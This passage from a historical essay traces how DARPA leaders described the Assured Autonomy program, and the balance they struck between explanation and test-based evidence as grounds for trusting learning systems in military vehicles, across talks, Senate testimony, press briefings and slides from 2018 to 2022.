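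DARPA now seems to see the problem there too. In February 2026, Grosof presented a new program that would again combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026). He listed broad applicability and strong dialogue as the advantages of machine learning, and weak assurance, weak explanations and frequent errors as its disadvantages. Two of the complaints from 2018, about guarantees and explanations, thus remain almost unchanged on his list. The other two, about adaptation and the need for training data, are among the things he hoped to improve.

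Grosof also wanted safety rules "built into models, not tacked on outside." His example was a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. By that standard, the monitors that Assured Autonomy placed around its neural networks belong to the older approach.

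## How DARPA's leaders presented assured learning systems

When DARPA's director and deputy director presented AI Next, they talked about partnership, robustness and explanation, and seldom mentioned Assured Autonomy by name. They usually brought it up when senators or reporters asked about ethics, testing or weapons.

They also gave two grounds for trusting a machine that learns. One is that the machine can explain its answers, and the other is evidence from proofs, tests and monitoring that it will behave safely. A machine can have either without the other. An explanation is most useful to someone who has to accept or reject a particular answer, such as an analyst looking at a satellite image. Evidence is more useful to someone deciding whether a vehicle can go into service, because that decision comes before the vehicle has done anything that needs explaining.

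| Date | Speaker | Audience | Named Assured Autonomy? | Main ground for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Neema | Software researchers | Yes, in the title | Evidence, judging by the title |
| September 2018 | DARPA's director | Anniversary symposium | Not in the press account | Performance guarantees |
| March 2019 | Highnam, prepared remarks | Senators | No | Explanation |
| March 2019 | Highnam, answers to questions | Senators | Yes | Evidence |
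| May 2019 | DARPA's director and Highnam | Reporters | Yes, when asked about ethics and weapons | Both |
| March 2020 | I2O's director | Public slides | Yes | Both |
| January 2021 | Neema | Testing specialists | Yes | Evidence |

### Two audiences in 2018

On May 7, 2018, Neema opened the conference on high-confidence software in Annapolis, Maryland, with an hour-long keynote called "Assured Autonomy". Launchbury had spoken at the same conference the year before. According to the agenda on the website of SoS-VO, an online community for security researchers, two of the next three talks were about applying mathematical proof to neural networks. On the second day, Ewen Denney spoke about safety cases. Denney later helped develop the method for calculating the probability that a taxiing aircraft is near the centerline. The audience already judged software by proofs and tests, so Neema would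 not have had to persuade them that trust should rest on evidence.

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next on September 7 at the end of D60, a symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the campaign three tasks: to concentrate on contextual reasoning, apply AI to difficult security problems, and analyze how current AI works internally. The analysis was partly meant to provide "the robust performance guarantee essential for military and safety critical systems."

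That is very close to the purpose of Assured Autonomy, though the magazine does not report that Walker named the program. He seemed to expect the guarantee to come from understanding how a network works internally. Neema's researchers did some of that, but they also relied on simulated tests and on monitors outside the network.

Walker called the campaign a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan," which confirms the average of about $400 million a year. He also said that 80 of DARPA's 250 programs, or about a third, were related to AI. The estimate of two-fifths, which used the agency's 2016 total, was therefore too high.

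### The AI Colloquium

In November 2018, DARPA (2018) announced an AI Colloquium for March 6 and 7, 2019, in Alexandria, Virginia. The agency said it aimed to turn AI systems from tools into "trusted, collaborative partners in problem solving." Researchers and program managers would present work on AI and its military uses, including aviation.

It is not clear whether anyone presented Assured Autonomy at the AI Colloquium, though it would have been an obvious place to do so. No agenda or full list of talks has turned up. John Everett, I2O's deputy director, expected 18 briefings and a more technical audience than usual, according to *Sneaking a Peek at DARPA's AI Colloquium*, a preview from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The preview names five DARPA efforts, including Explainable AI and a program for finding cyberattacks, but not Assured Autonomy. USC Viterbi's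 *Pedro Szekely Keynote at DARPA AI Colloquium* (2019) confirms that one talk, a keynote on natural language processing, took place. DARPA put videos of the event on its AI Next web page, and these could show whether anyone presented the program.

Highnam later told senators that about 700 people attended. He singled out a panel on ethics led by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. AFCEA's preview of the panel, *DARPA to Tackle Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of a self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian to raise the ethical and legal question of who would be responsible. Assured Autonomy was meant to address the engineering problem of keeping the car from hitting anyone. This overlap between ethics and engineering also brought the program into the Senate's discussion of ethics a few days later.

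### Highnam before the Senate

Highnam testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 12, 2019. Cronk's Defense Department news story, *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, named Walker as the witness and attributed Highnam's words to him. The committee's official hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), lists Highnam.

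In his written statement, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) described three programs in detail. Lifelong Learning Machines would develop systems that keep learning as they work without forgetting what they learned before. Explainable AI would help people judge how far to trust a system. Machine Common Sense would give computers some of the everyday knowledge people take for granted.

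Highnam wrote that the lifelong learning research was expected to build in limits and improve safety, but he did not describe how anyone would check that those limits held. He also did not mention Assured Autonomy, even though lifelong learning makes the problem that program addresses more pressing, because earlier tests become less reliable as a machine changes.

He also said that third-wave machines, which reason in context, would allow unmanned vehicles to carry out critical missions "safely and with high degrees of autonomy," a benefit that Assured Autonomy was pursuing by other means. When he discussed the robustness of existing AI, he called its failure modes "poorly understood," but his examples were satellite imagery, cyberattack warnings, supply chains and microbiology, and none of these examples involved a vehicle.

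In his opening remarks, Highnam showed the senators the image of a panda that a vision system had mistaken for a gibbon. He then showed a stop sign with a small sticker on it that a trained system had classified as a speed limit sign. He said AI had to acquire common sense and be able to explain where an inference came from, or "trust won't come into place."

The pictures are good evidence that these systems are brittle, but they do little to show that explanation is the remedy. If a car misreads a stop sign at 40 miles an hour, its passengers have no time to use an explanation. One might help an engineer afterwards by showing that the network reacted to the sticker, but preventing the crash would require something else, such as tests with altered signs, a monitor that detects suspicious images, or a map of stop signs.

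Highnam came much closer to this view when Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses about their biggest ethical concerns. He was concerned about bias that people introduce, often unintentionally, when they choose training data, and about putting technology into use before anyone fully understands how it can fail. To illustrate the second concern, he described a program that appears in the transcript as "short autonomy," almost certainly a mishearing of Assured Autonomy. He said that adding machine learning to a ground vehicle or an aircraft can make it more flexible in unexpected conditions, but that people should think hard before putting it on a street or in the air without assurance that it will "operate within safe limits."

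In this answer, assurance has to come before deployment and does not depend on the vehicle explaining itself. Highnam was more explicit after the hearing, in a written reply to Senator Martin Heinrich, who had asked how the Defense Department was dealing with ethics and safety in military AI. Highnam said that several DARPA programs addressed safety but named only Assured Autonomy, which he said would help the military field learning systems "that can be trusted to operate safely in uncertain environments."

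That is the clearest case of a DARPA leader basing trust on evidence. It also uses the word "uncertain", whereas Neema's 2017 slides promised to guarantee safety in "adversarial" environments. The change is small but significant because "uncertain" is more modest. Bad weather can make an environment uncertain, but an adversary might look for a network's weak points, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign.

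Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for putting AI into use, answered a similar question differently. Senator Mazie Hirono asked him whether the department had separate efforts to deal with errors and unwanted outcomes from AI. Shanahan promised rigorous testing, but the DARPA program he cited was Explainable AI, which he called a major component of AI Next. His written answer is limited evidence, but it suggests that DARPA had communicated its work on explanation more clearly than its work on assurance to the people who would field its technology.

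### Questions from reporters

Walker and Highnam met reporters on May 1, 2019 (transcript in Defense Writers Group, 2019). Walker described the third wave of AI as people and machines becoming partners. Highnam summarized the three waves as "describe," "recognize" and "explain," and said that a third-wave system should give an answer in context and help its user trust it.

Highnam then said that trust has many sides, and that people who start a car trust that the brakes will work. Drivers trust ordinary brakes without needing an explanation, because brakes have worked before and manufacturers test them. The example, which recalls Neema's 2017 braking example, fits Assured Autonomy better than it fits the explanatory AI Highnam was describing.

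Highnam told the reporters that machine learning was not yet ready for use on its own where safety was critical. DARPA was therefore exploring systems that could monitor themselves and recognize when conditions no longer matched their training. That fairly describes the monitors in Assured Autonomy, but he connected it with the program only later, when a reporter asked about ethical standards and testing.

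He called Assured Autonomy "a really good program to watch," and his answer was more precise than most of DARPA's public descriptions. He said that a conventional control system can be rigid and that adding machine learning lets it adapt to a wider range of conditions. The program would guarantee performance within a set of conditions, the "operating envelope," that would be larger than the original control system's but "not fully broad."

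Another reporter asked what role people would have once autonomous systems carried weapons. Walker replied that a human should still make the lethal decision. He then said that testing such machines in the traditional way would require an almost infinite number of test points, and that Assured Autonomy was about finding another way. Highnam added that the problem continues after deployment. He compared a learning system in unfamiliar conditions to a drug approved for one illness and prescribed for another.

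The reporters were asking about more than testing. Good evidence can show that a vehicle stays within its limits, but people still have to decide what those limits should be and whether to arm the vehicle at all. DARPA's biology office already had a separate panel for ethical and legal questions. Highnam said the agency was still working out an equivalent for AI.

DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019), a July summary on the website of a Defense Department information center, appears to cover the same meeting. It includes the three waves, the aim of making current AI more robust, and Highnam's remark about moving toward explanation, but it omits Assured Autonomy, which both men had recommended.

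### Engineers and testers

In a March 2020 set of slides titled *AI*, William Scherlis, the director of I2O, divided his office's work into core AI, mission applications, engineering systems with embedded AI, and continuous evaluation (Scherlis 2020). He listed Assured Autonomy only under engineering, along with Explainable AI and a program for designing cyber-physical systems, and put Machine Common Sense under core AI. This division is further evidence that DARPA was looking to programs other than Assured Autonomy for a new kind of AI.

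Explainable AI appears under all four headings, and Scherlis also chose it as the featured example for engineering, where he described its purpose as helping people "understand, trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. Surprisingly, he left Assured Autonomy out of continuous evaluation, although the program had introduced the term "continual assurance." On that slide, he called for managing evidence to support accreditation decisions, which is largely what an assurance case does. The categories clearly overlapped, so the list is better evidence of emphasis than of strict boundaries.

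Scherlis did give the program some prominence. An earlier slide about applying AI to military missions presents explanation and evidence together. It shows "Assured Autonomy" with the words "explain" and "analyze/assure," a reference to an underwater vehicle, and a diagram label for safety cases.

On January 28, 2021, Neema spoke to people closer to the decision about deployment, at the panel on operational testing hosted by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. He warned in his slides that traditional measures of test coverage become "meaningless" for learned components. Testers can count how many lines or branches of an ordinary program they have tried, but running every line of a neural network's code tells them very little about which images it will misread.

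Hava Siegelmann, who had managed Lifelong Learning Machines at DARPA, was on the same panel. Siegelmann's slides present continued learning as a cure for brittleness and describe adaptive systems as "smarter and impossible to predict." In this view, an unchanging system is easy to attack. Neema, by contrast, listed learning and adaptation among the obstacles to assurance. The two views are compatible, because unpredictability can make a system harder to test as well as harder to attack.

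Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, pointed out that the monitors in Neema's approach, which keep a system safe while it operates, need testing too. A faulty monitor could miss a danger or keep stopping a vehicle for no reason, so adding one moves part of the safety problem into another piece of software. A monitor is still worthwhile if it is simpler than the network it checks, but engineers have to show that it works.

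Zacharias also wanted designers to build in "explainers" and sensors that would let testers see how a system was reasoning. Testers could then use these explanations as evidence. In the taxiing experiments, for example, a tool that showed the network responding to the aircraft's shadow could have helped researchers find the fault sooner, though they would still have needed to test whether a correction worked.

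Zacharias reported that the test office was already receiving plans for testing partially autonomous components and was working on interim guidelines. The office's May 2022 notice about the DARPA program named William Martin as project lead. It repeats the definition of continual assurance and says the tools are expected to be useful in both commercial and military systems. Although the program was due to end that year, the notice describes the choice of test problems in the future tense and gives no results. It is evidence that the test office was interested in the program, but not that testers were using its tools.
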